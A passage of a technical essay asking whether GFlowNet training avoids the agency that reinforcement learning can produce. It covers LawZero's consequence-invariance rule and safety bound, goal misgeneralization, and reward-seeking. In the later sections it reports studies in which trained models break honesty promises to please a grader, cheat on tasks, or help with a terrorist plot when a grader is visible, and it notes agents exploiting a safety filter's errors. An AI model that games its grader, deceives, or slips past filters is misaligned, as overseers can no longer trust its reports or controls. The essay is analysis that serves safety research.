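His example is the board game Go. Suppose only one move in 100 is good at each turn, and a player makes about 100 moves. Someone who moved at random would get them all right with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Taking the logarithm gives about 664 bits. The laws of physics, by contrast, score zero because they don't favor any outcome.

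Under these assumptions, MEG gives the same result. Each choice among 100 moves can contribute at most 6.64 bits, and a player who always finds the only good move scores the full amount. In the two-letter example, random building reaches {a,b} half the time, so a policy that reaches it every time scores 1 bit. The GFlowNet reaches {a,b} no more often than random building does, so this measure gives no evidence that it aims for {a,b}.

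The 2026 paper develops the idea by describing a statistical signature of intention, in which a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. Its example is a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and blocks the dangerous ones. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the checker might have to make 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the whole pattern would have a probability of 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. If a single mistaken belief could cause many of the errors at once, the pattern would be much more likely.

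They also score the danger of a particular system as the increase in the log-odds of a specified harm when people deploy it, compared with a system that never answers. If deployment raised the chance of the harm from one in a million to one in a thousand, the score would be about 10 bits. The score measures an effect that people care about. However, an honest answer that someone misuses could raise it as much as a deceptive one, so a high score doesn't show that the system was aiming at the harm.

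Improbable success is not enough for agency. A program that prints the first 200 digits of pi produces output that random typing would match with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>, the same probability as in the Go example. Bengio's definition excludes the program because it overcomes no opposition, but the bit count does not measure opposition.

Comparing scores between tasks is equally misleading. A sampler that fills a 16-by-16 grid of spins in a fixed order, making them all point up or all point down with equal probability, has a MEG of 255 bits for the finished grid. The Connect-4 player described in the previous section, unlike the sampler, has an opponent to beat, but it can score at most 59 bits in a game because it has no more than 21 turns and seven columns to choose from.

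Bengio uses the bit count to argue that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to find one by chance. But highly accurate predictors are also extremely rare in that space, and training finds them because it selects for accuracy. So rarity is reassuring only if training does not also select for agency, which Bengio makes a condition of the argument. The 2026 paper narrows the comparison to how rare dangerous predictors are among those with similar training losses.

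### Looking inside

All these measures except the causal criterion describe behaviour in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different choice at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They also stress that a low score may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an influence on behaviour that a test of task success could miss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid. In some grids, two routes were equally short, but one passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key 67 percent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key. In other tests, where a key opened a door on the way to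 the goal, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. It seems to have been drawn to keys whether or not they were useful.

The same researchers also used probes to read a rough map from the model's activations, showing where it represented itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help distinguish a model that misjudges the goal's location from one that is heading somewhere else. The equivalent for a GFlowNet would be to find out whether a sampler proposes one explanation too often because it weighs the evidence wrongly or because it is responding to what readers will do.

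Other recent measures cover different parts of agency. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures an agent's ability to influence its environment, which belongs with affordances in Fornasiere and colleagues' scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It grades purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Part of the test checks whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to persuade it to adopt another. This part suits a chatbot but not a sampler that only assembles molecules, because the sampler can't hold a conversation.

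Some researchers doubt that any such measurement can be objective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The two-letter sampler gives them some support. It scores 0.09 bits if we count its building steps, 0.18 if we treat the finished object as a single choice among three, and 0.07 if we look at whether the gardener mends the sprinkler.

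Still, each of those numbers is well defined once we specify what it is measured relative to, just as a passenger's speed is well defined once we say whether it is relative to the train or to the ground. For safety, the relevant frame is usually clear enough, because we care whether a system's outputs depend on how those outputs will affect people and people's control over the system.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to utilities that depend on a network's hidden activations. Researchers could then search a sampler of explanations for activations that represent readers' reactions, and test whether a utility based on them predicts the sampler's choices better than the evidence does.

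## Which training signals must be excluded to keep a sampler non-agentic?

According to LawZero, training must exclude any signal that depends on what happens when people use the network's outputs, and must not teach the network to imitate people. These rules allow reinforcement learning algorithms whose reward comes from a fixed dataset, so they don't exclude GFlowNets as a class. Whether a particular GFlowNet passes depends on its reward.

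### How the proposal changed

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues relied mainly on the training objective to keep the system non-agentic. The objective would be fixed in advance, never involve interaction with the world, and have a single best solution. The system would also keep no memory between queries. They distinguished the system from a reinforcement learner in a simulated environment partly by its lack of an explicit reward signal. This distinction is awkward because the same paper describes a GFlowNet as sampling in proportion to a reward.

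A single best solution determines what a perfectly trained network would do, but real networks stop short of it. The March 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues therefore examined the path of training. Neither a randomly initialized network nor an ideal predictor has coherent goals, so the danger is that the network acquires them in between. The overview introduced consequence invariance to prevent this, and the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues made it a formal requirement.

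LawZero also changed how the system should treat its own influence. In 2025, it suggested asking the system for predictions that assume its answer will have no effect, for instance because someone will delete it at once. Critics on internet forums objected that people ask for predictions to act on them, so such a system would describe a world slightly different from the real one. In the 2026 design, the system instead predicts what would happen if a particular answer were released.

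A forecasting question can have more than one correct answer when publishing the forecast changes the probability of the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 percent, but a forecast of 90 percent would start a panic and raise the chance to 90 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate. In the July paper, a separate program called the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. These rules still introduce a preference about the world into the system, but they are in code that people wrote and can audit.

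The rule against imitation works by changing the training data. Most text is rewritten as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached, so "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a particular society said so in 2025. The network learns to explain why people write such things, and its explanation must include a probability that the claim is true. A passage in which someone schemes to keep power is then evidence about the writer, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to continue it.

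### Consequence invariance

Informally, consequence invariance means that training must not reward or select a network because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved copy to keep. A laboratory that kept the copy whose forecasts proved most accurate after release would break the rule, because a forecaster can score well by making the world more predictable.

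The network may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for giving the wrong probability that a bridge will collapse, but not for giving an answer that led to the collapse. People can record what happened after an answer and add it to the dataset for a new training run, as another fact for the network to explain.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year. We could swap heads and tails in every possible future without changing the past or the probability of any future. A network with no preference between heads and tails should treat the original and swapped futures alike.

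Bengio and colleagues generalize this to every reshuffling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle, it gives the same probability to a statement y in context x as to their shuffled versions:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

A training objective is invariant if it gives the same score to a predictor and its shuffled counterpart. An objective that added a bonus whenever the coin landed heads would not be invariant, because an equally accurate predictor would lose the bonus after the swap. The exact posterior is invariant because it depends only on the prior, which the shuffle preserves, and on the dataset, which records only past events.

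The formal requirement applies to the training process, not to the network at every moment. An untrained network would almost certainly fail it, because its errors are lopsided by chance.

### A random walk with a hidden goal

The July paper illustrates what the definition excludes with a number z that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The network predicts the probability of a step up, and its released prediction becomes the true probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one the network should give.

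A network could use this freedom to pursue a goal. For example, it could bring z to 10 and hold it there by predicting 3/4 whenever z was below 10 and 1/4 whenever z was above 10.

The relevant shuffle is a mirror that exchanges up with down and z with −z. A step up from 5 corresponds to a step down from −5, so an invariant network's probabilities of a step up from 5 and from −5 must add up to 1. We can check several goals against this condition:

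| Goal | Probability of a step up from 5 | Probability of a step up from −5 | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Reach 10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | No |
| Reach 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Yes |
| Reach 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | Yes |

The definition excludes the goal of reaching 10 but allows the goal of reaching 0, because mirroring does not move 0. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit. The last row shows that it extends to any goal that includes its own mirror image. Starting from 5, a network with the goal in that row would behave exactly like one aiming for 10 unless z fell to 0.

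More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, z moves around a circle from a random starting point. Every rotation of the circle is then a permitted shuffle, so an invariant network cannot steer towards any particular position.

The real world may have few useful symmetries for the goals that matter most. For example, "the operators switch the system off" has no obvious counterpart that is equally probable and easy to state. The July paper acknowledges that the protection depends on how many such symmetries its query language can express, but does not analyse this. The informal rule is more useful here because it forbids rewarding a network for staying switched on, even if that outcome has no such counterpart.

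### Which reinforcement learning is excluded

The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, because approval is an effect of the answer on a person. It also excludes rewarding an agent for the results of its work in live software or a laboratory. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives that optimize anticipated future performance, as in planning with a learned model of the world, so training on simulated consequences instead of real ones still breaks the rule.

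The Connect-4 player described earlier would also fail because, although it learned from a GFlowNet loss, its reward depended on how its moves changed the game.

Conversely, a reinforcement learning algorithm can pass. Path consistency learning, for example, passes with the same rewards that trajectory balance does, because their losses match.

The July paper allows a learned component that decides which database to search or which simulation to run, provided its success is measured by improvement in the Predictor's own training objective and not by an effect in the world. Many researchers would call training such a component reinforcement learning. The paper does rule out training the Predictor itself through live interaction and feedback on the results.

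### Three rewards for a GFlowNet

LawZero has not said which GFlowNet rewards satisfy its rule. The verdicts in this table are an analysis based on the rule, not LawZero's own findings:

| Reward | Does it depend on the effects of the output? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prior times likelihood of a fixed dataset | No | Seems to pass |
| Human approval or an outcome in the world | Yes | Fails |
| Score from a learned Predictor | It depends on the question and on the Predictor's errors | Unclear |

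The wet-grass sampler has the first kind of reward. Its training looks like reinforcement learning, but nothing the gardener does after reading an explanation changes the reward.

A GFlowNet usually trains on objects it has built itself. This doesn't break the July paper's rule against a loop in which the model's released outputs produce its training updates, because the explanations it builds for training are not released. They are used only in a formula that compares them with old data.

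The designers could still select for consequences even if the reward formula contains none. They would do so if they trained five samplers and kept the one whose explanations customers liked best, or if they raised the reward exponent because customers preferred more decisive answers. The prior must also be neutral. If the designers gave extra prior weight to explanations that tend to get the sprinkler mended, they would build a preference for that outcome into the reward without any feedback.

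The 2026 rule excludes human approval as a training signal, even if the GFlowNet samples in proportion to approval rather than maximizing it. Collecting the ratings once and freezing them does not help, because a network fitted to old ratings predicts how people will react to new answers, and the rule also excludes predicted consequences. The 2025 conditions are less clear on this point. Bengio and colleagues objected to training on approval then too, but a frozen approval score could satisfy their conditions of a fixed objective, a static dataset and a single optimum.

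The third reward is harder to judge because it depends on what the Predictor scores. A score for how well an explanation accounts for existing records approximates prior times likelihood. But if the Predictor scores whether the explanation would persuade the gardener to act, the reward is a predicted consequence and must be excluded.

Even a score of the first kind contains errors, and training will favour explanations that the Predictor overrates. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a similar danger for AI agents. If an agent is trained separately from its safety filter, by reinforcement learning with data on what the filter has rejected, it might find actions that the filter wrongly accepts. He proposes training the agent and the filter together, as one network that answers different kinds of question, and avoiding optimizing the agent's behaviour where the filter is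 uncertain.

A sampler that exploits such errors does not necessarily have a preference about the world. It may produce nonsense that scores well, like the useless molecule in the earlier example. The problem is worse if the Predictor also learns from the sampler's explanations, as it does in LawZero's design. Training might then favour explanations that change the Predictor in ways that raise their own scores. This would select outputs for their effect, though only for an effect inside the training system. LawZero's rule concerns the effects of releasing answers, so it does not clearly cover this case.

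In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested a GFlowNet that samples experiments in proportion to how much information each would provide about competing theories. A second network would estimate the information gain from simulated theories and outcomes. Since information gain is a predicted consequence of running the experiment, this reward would break the 2026 rule if the rule applied to every part of the system. Bengio and colleagues also warned that such a system might favour tampering with its sources of information, and recommended excluding tampering from the experiments it considers.

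### The Predictor and the Explainer

LawZero does not apply the rule to every part of its system. The learned sampler is the Explainer, which makes proposals for the Predictor to weigh. In the March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call these components the generator and the estimator, and they require strict neutrality only of the estimator. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator judges them neutrally.

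They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. LawZero's case for safety therefore does not depend on GFlowNets being non-agentic. A GFlowNet serving as the Explainer would fill the role in which the design tolerates some agency.

The wet-grass example shows how far that tolerance can go. The sampler's target gives the sprinkler a probability of 7/8. Suppose the Explainer suggests considering whether it rained. The Predictor gives rain a probability of 5/8, and the sprinkler a probability of 4/5 if it rained and 1 if it did not. Averaging over the two cases gives

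$$\tfrac{5}{8} \times \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{3}{8} \times 1 = \tfrac{7}{8}$$

Considering rain doesn't change the answer. Considering any other topic doesn't change it either, as long as the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another. An Explainer with an agenda would therefore gain nothing by choosing the topics.

But real networks are not perfectly consistent. If the Predictor wrongly put the probability of the sprinkler given rain at 2/5, the average would fall to 5/8, while the Predictor's direct answer might still be 7/8. An Explainer could then lower the estimate by mentioning rain, or keep it high by omitting it. Training penalizes such inconsistencies but will not remove them all.

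The July paper treats the final answer as part of the Predictor's output, even when the answer averages over statements the Explainer chose. On that definition, the Explainer's choices can affect whether the Predictor as a whole is neutral. The freedom the March overview gives the generator is therefore safe only to the extent that the Predictor is consistent.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

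The July paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, even with a safety filter in place. The theorem sorts networks into bands with similar training loss and states that, at every training step,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

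R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. Training also makes accurate networks far more common overall, but this does not count towards C<sub>bad</sub> because C<sub>bad</sub> compares only networks with similar losses.

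Suppose that at most one in a trillion random networks in each band is dangerous, and that training multiplies the dangerous share by at most 1,000. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

The proof is short. In each band, dangerous networks make up at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> of what training produces, so an average over the bands cannot exceed that figure. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic if one assumes a limit on C<sub>bad</sub>. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the chance of training a dangerous system extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The result depends almost entirely on those conditions, because Bengio and colleagues do not prove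 that either factor is small and say that neither can be computed directly.

Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C<sub>bad</sub>. If no training signal depends on harm, training can favour dangerous networks only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something the signals do depend on, such as accuracy. This argument is plausible, but the theorem's proof does not use consequence invariance.

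The wider safety argument also requires that the prior and the dataset are neutral, that harm can come only from many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that a perfect Predictor, behind its filter, is safe enough over a whole period of use. The theorem measures danger by what the posterior predicts, so it does not protect against hazards that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

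When explaining the guarantee to 80,000 Hours, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialized network. Very little could, but the theorem needs a stronger claim. Its low-loss bands contain only networks that predict the world well, and random initialization almost never produces one. We need to know what share of those accurate networks is dangerous, and we can't infer that from the incompetence of a typical random network.

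The July paper supports the stronger claim with a geometric argument. It treats a network's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each query, and the training loss is assumed to fix the vector's length. If there are 10,000 queries, 100 of which matter for a particular harm, and the vector points in a random direction, those 100 coordinates account for 1 percent of its squared length on average. By a formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that they account for 10 percent or more is below 10<sup>−313</sup>. If a network is dangerous only when its errors are that concentrated, dangerous networks are extremely rare.

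### Objections to the safety argument

The geometric estimate can fail if the training loss gives little weight to harmful errors. Suppose that errors on the 100 harm-related queries count only a hundredth as much towards the loss as other errors. Networks with a given loss can then have much larger errors on those queries. Those errors will typically make up about half of the arrow's squared length, a concentration that seemed almost impossible under the original estimate.

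Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which would prevent the imbalance in the example. But designers would have to know which questions matter, and large networks may have other directions in which errors add little to the loss. Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that such Predictors are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

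A second objection is that training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues a goal training never rewarded. The July paper argues that the bound covers dangerous errors whatever their cause. To cause harm, an inner optimizer would have to distort many answers about safety, and networks that do this already count towards R<sub>shell</sub>.

This reply classifies inner optimizers correctly but does not show that they are rare. Treating the errors as random does not establish this, because one mechanism could coordinate thousands of them. The 2025 proposal gave another reason for optimism. Its prior halves the probability of a theory for every extra bit of description, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. However, that penalty applies to the theories the system considers, and it is less clear how strongly training penalizes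 a hidden goal in the weights of the network that considers them.

Consequence invariance is also hard to test from behaviour alone, because to catch a violation an auditor would have to find a suitable shuffle of the future and show that the network treats the original and shuffled versions differently. The July paper proposes an objective that gives a query and its shuffled version equal weight, which is meant to guarantee invariance by construction. Auditors could check much of this by reading the training code.

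A symmetrical objective may not be enough, because the formal definition also requires symmetrical training steps. A network that reads text may learn faster about one sentence than about its mirror image because the words differ. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say they may eventually need to relax it. They also leave open exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

Forum critics raise the more basic objection that science requires action. Observing that two things occur together does not show which causes the other, so scientists run experiments. The critics argue that an AI that cannot intervene in the world can only organize what people already know, and will fall behind systems that explore for themselves.

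The first part of this objection is too strong. A dataset can include the results of other people's experiments, and some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes come before effects. LawZero also allows people or the Scaffold to run new experiments and add the results to a later dataset. But the critics are right that someone has to decide which experiments to run. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system will average over both and have no drive to find out which is right.

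The demand for systems that act has also changed LawZero's plans. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the safety filter is an agentic Scientist AI. It would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal safely. He expects similar mathematics to provide guarantees for this agent, but the July theorem covers only the Predictor.

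## Does the training algorithm matter when the target is the same?

The training algorithm can matter because the target determines only what a perfectly trained sampler would produce for the kinds of input it trained on. The target doesn't determine which errors a real sampler makes, how the network computes its outputs, or what it does with unfamiliar inputs. If the training thesis is right, we would expect to find evidence of an agent in the last two.

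Most of the differences between algorithms seem to come from the sequences they train on. Whether the algorithm is called a GFlowNet or reinforcement learning matters much less.

### The same updates under two names

Trajectory balance with a fixed backward policy is the same algorithm as path consistency learning, so swapping one for the other changes nothing, even on unfamiliar inputs. When a network trains on its own samples, a policy gradient on the soft return also makes the same updates on average.

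Individual updates can still differ, because each method's estimate of the gradient contains its own random errors. These errors can lead the two methods to different networks, just as different random seeds can with a single algorithm. But there is no obvious reason why this noise would consistently make GFlowNets less agentic.

Complete algorithms differ more than their losses do. PPO learns only from the network's recent output, while trajectory balance and path consistency learning can also learn from stored sequences (replay) or entirely from a fixed dataset.

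### A mistake with zero loss

A policy that always begins with b but is otherwise identical to the correct forward policy for the two-letter example still stops after b with probability 3/5 and adds a with probability 2/5. It produces {b} 60 percent of the time, {a,b} 40 percent of the time and never {a}, although the target probability of {a} is 1/8.

Suppose the network's estimate of Z is 5 instead of 8, and the backward policy is an even split. The trajectory balance loss is then zero on both sequences the network produces. For "b, then stop", the flow is 5 × 3/5 = 3, which equals the reward of {b}. For "b, then a", it is 5 × 2/5 = 2, which equals half the reward of {a,b}.

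If a network in this state never started a sequence with *a* and trained only on its own samples, it would never correct the mistake. In practice it would start with *a* very rarely, so the correction might take an extremely long time. Replaying a stored sequence that began with *a* would produce an enormous loss and start to correct the error at once. The same is true of path consistency learning. Ent-PPO, the adapted version of PPO, could get stuck in the same way, and its method does not include replay.

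Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a general result about when a small loss means an accurate sampler. Let p be the sampler's distribution over finished objects and p* the target. For trajectory balance, their theorem implies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \le 2\sqrt{C \times \text{average loss}}$$

The average is over the practice sequences, and C measures how well those sequences cover the sampler's mistakes. To find C, we compare how often the sampler follows each sequence with how often an ideal sampler would, and calculate each sequence's share of the total discrepancy. We then divide each share by the sequence's frequency among the practice sequences, and C is the largest result.

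If the average loss is 0.0001 and C is 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.02, so the sampler is very accurate. If C is 10,000, the limit is 2, so the sampler could be badly wrong. In the example above, the sampler makes mistakes on sequences that never come up in practice, so C is infinite and the theorem puts no limit on the divergences.

Hu and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, an upper bound on the sum of the two divergences shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The bound can shrink only to a floor, set by imbalances that no small change to the weights would reduce. A neural network may have such a floor, but a table with a separate entry for every state does not.

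When a network trains on its own samples, the guarantee also requires the mix of samples to change slowly enough as the network learns. Replay and some random exploration help with this. The paper contains no experiments, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to check whether real neural networks meet the conditions.

Samplers trained toward the same target can make very different errors in practice. Trajectory balance and detailed balance are both GFlowNet losses, but in the Ising model experiments described earlier, trajectory balance came close to the target and detailed balance missed it badly.

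### Errors from the data and from the network

Sometimes designers cannot score new objects during training, perhaps because each score requires a laboratory experiment, and have only a fixed set of scored examples. They usually fit a second network to those scores and train the GFlowNet on its predictions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Proxy* that the predictions can be wrong for objects unlike the examples, and that training then builds the errors into the policy.

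Their alternative trains only on the true scores in the dataset. It first estimates which building steps matter using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour, and then removes the steps that seem least useful. This replaces one kind of error with another, since removing a step can make some objects impossible to build. Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining objects keep their relative probabilities in the new target, and that the total distortion equals the lost objects' share of the reward.

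In the two-letter example, removing the first step to a would make {a} impossible to produce, and the sampler would produce {b} with probability 3/7 and {a,b} with probability 4/7. The distortion is 1/8, which was the probability of {a} before the step was removed.

An omission like this can look like a preference. In the wet-grass reading, if a sampler never produces {a}, all its explanations include the sprinkler, so the gardener always mends it. Someone who saw only the explanations might suspect that the sampler was trying to get the sprinkler mended, when training had only dropped one of the three explanations.

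Other errors remain whichever training algorithm is used. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026) study samplers that build graphs one connection at a time. A common type of graph network represents each node by combining information from its neighbours. In one of their examples, this makes two possible next connections look identical to the network, so it must give each a probability of 50 percent. No training loss can make it match a target of 90 percent for one and 10 percent for the other.

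The sampler could match every target tested, from 10 to 90 percent, once it had a memory of how it had built the graph so far. The versions with and without this memory were both trained by trajectory balance, so the difference came from the network's design.

### Goals that match the reward only in training

In goal misgeneralization, a network learns a goal that earned the reward in training but no longer matches it in new situations. Langosco and co-workers described a standard example in 2022, a video-game program that ran past the coin. Its training did not favour getting the coin over reaching the end of the level.

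A network can make this kind of mistake without maximizing anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the coin experiment with a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease. The classifier had no goal, but it had the same problem because a misleading clue predicted the right answers in training.

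A GFlowNet can learn to rely on misleading clues too. Suppose a sampler is trained to propose explanations for wet grass using evidence from many gardens, and in all of them the water meter showed heavy use only on Saturdays. A sampler that uses the day of the week would propose the same explanations as one that uses the meter reading, and have the same loss. The two would propose different explanations if the meter reading were low on a Saturday.

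This would only be a mistake about evidence. But if the sampler wrote instructions for the gardener's robot, a similar coincidence could give the sampler a wrong goal. For example, if the highest-scoring gardens in training were always the greenest, the network might learn to plan for green gardens and keep doing so for a gardener who wanted ripe wheat.

Which clue a network learns to use depends on which is easier to learn, given the network's design, its initial weights and the order of its updates. The target doesn't determine this, so algorithms could differ even with the same target and data, although the argument gives no reason to think that training a GFlowNet would lead to a better choice of clue.

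### Networks that seek reward

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model can earn high rewards without any concept of a grader, so high rewards alone do not make it reward-seeking.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model might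 not believe such claims in a prompt, or might realise it was being tested.

They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
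|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early model's behaviour depended much less on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 programming tests, the later models also sided more with the grader on style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement not involving the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

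Designers can often correct a misleading clue by adding training cases that expose it. For example, once the coin moves around, running to the end of the level no longer reliably earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly will earn the reward in the new cases too. Their argument applies equally to a GFlowNet, because a reward-seeking network that gave every object the right probability would have zero loss.

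A reward-seeking GFlowNet would sample in proportion to its estimate of the reward. If the true reward was prior times likelihood, its explanations would be correct until something led it to overestimate the score that the scoring program would give the sprinkler. To be reward-seeking, it would have to represent its scoring program, which is far-fetched for a network that only assembles molecules but quite possible for one built on a large language model.

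This habit may also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and co-workers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

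### Which of these effects require a maximizer?

The o3 study follows reinforcement learning runs and does not compare them with other training methods, so we have to look at the proposed causes of the traits to judge whether a GFlowNet would develop them too.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a general account called the behavioral selection model, in which patterns of thought become more common in training the more they lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Patterns that were likely from the start have an advantage, and the account doesn't require any of them to be a maximizer.

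Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more exact version. Let s be a number that measures some trait of an output, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the output's probability. The average of s after the step is the old average of ω times s. The old average of ω itself is 1, because the new probabilities must sum to 1. The average trait therefore changes by

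$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. It implies that training makes a trait more common if outputs with it tend to gain probability, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

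They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that they trained with GRPO to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely predicted how this tendency grew.

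The paper applies the equation to reinforcement learning, but the algebra holds for any update that changes the probabilities of outputs, including a GFlowNet's. We can also apply it to a whole training run at once. Suppose the wet-grass sampler starts by making every choice with a coin toss. Training to the target multiplies the probability of {a} by 1/2, that of {b} by 3/2 and that of {a,b} by 1. Suppose also that the trait is whether the explanation leads the gardener to mend the sprinkler. The covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 1/8, so the share of samples with the trait rises from 3/4 to 7/8, although mending is not part of the reward.

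Every algorithm that reaches this target produces the same rise of 1/8. So once training has converged, the target thesis is correct for traits of the output on the inputs used in training.

The training algorithm matters before convergence. The arithmetic model had not converged, since it still followed wrong suggestions even though they earned it no reward. If its target was that of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with λ = 0.1, and the original model chose equally among four answers, the target would give the three wrong answers a combined probability of less than 0.02 percent. But following suggestions is an easy way to earn some reward early in training, so a GFlowNet trained on its own samples would probably learn the same habit at first.

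If s measures something inside the network, such as an activation that represents the grader, the equation gains a second term for how that activation changes with the weights when the output is held fixed. The target doesn't determine this term, so two networks could give every output the same probability and still represent the grader differently.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

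Working out what the grader rewards can help a model in every kind of task, so training can reinforce it more often than a habit that works in only one. If a model trains for ten rounds on each of 100 kinds of task, the habit gets at most ten rounds of reinforcement, while reasoning about the grader may get 1,000.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even when it is very rare at the start, if the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like this one.

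However, many general strategies are harmless. Arithmetic, for example, also helps in many tasks, but it isn't reward-seeking. The argument shows that varied training favours general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them.

Training a GFlowNet on many tasks with one set of weights would create the same pressure, but the target can limit the result. Suppose a language model's written reasoning is about the grader one time in 1,000. On a hard task, such reasoning earns a reward 90 percent of the time, and ordinary reasoning 45 percent. A simple reinforcement learner might keep only the successful answers, train on them and repeat. If the success rates stay the same, each round doubles the odds of reasoning about the grader, so after ten rounds the model does it about half the time.

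In KL-regularized reinforcement learning and relative trajectory balance, the target is the original model's distribution reweighted by reward. This target includes the reasoning, which is part of the text. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ = 0.1, the odds double only once, and the model reasons about the grader roughly two times in 1,000. Reducing λ further makes almost no difference, because failures already have almost no probability under the target.

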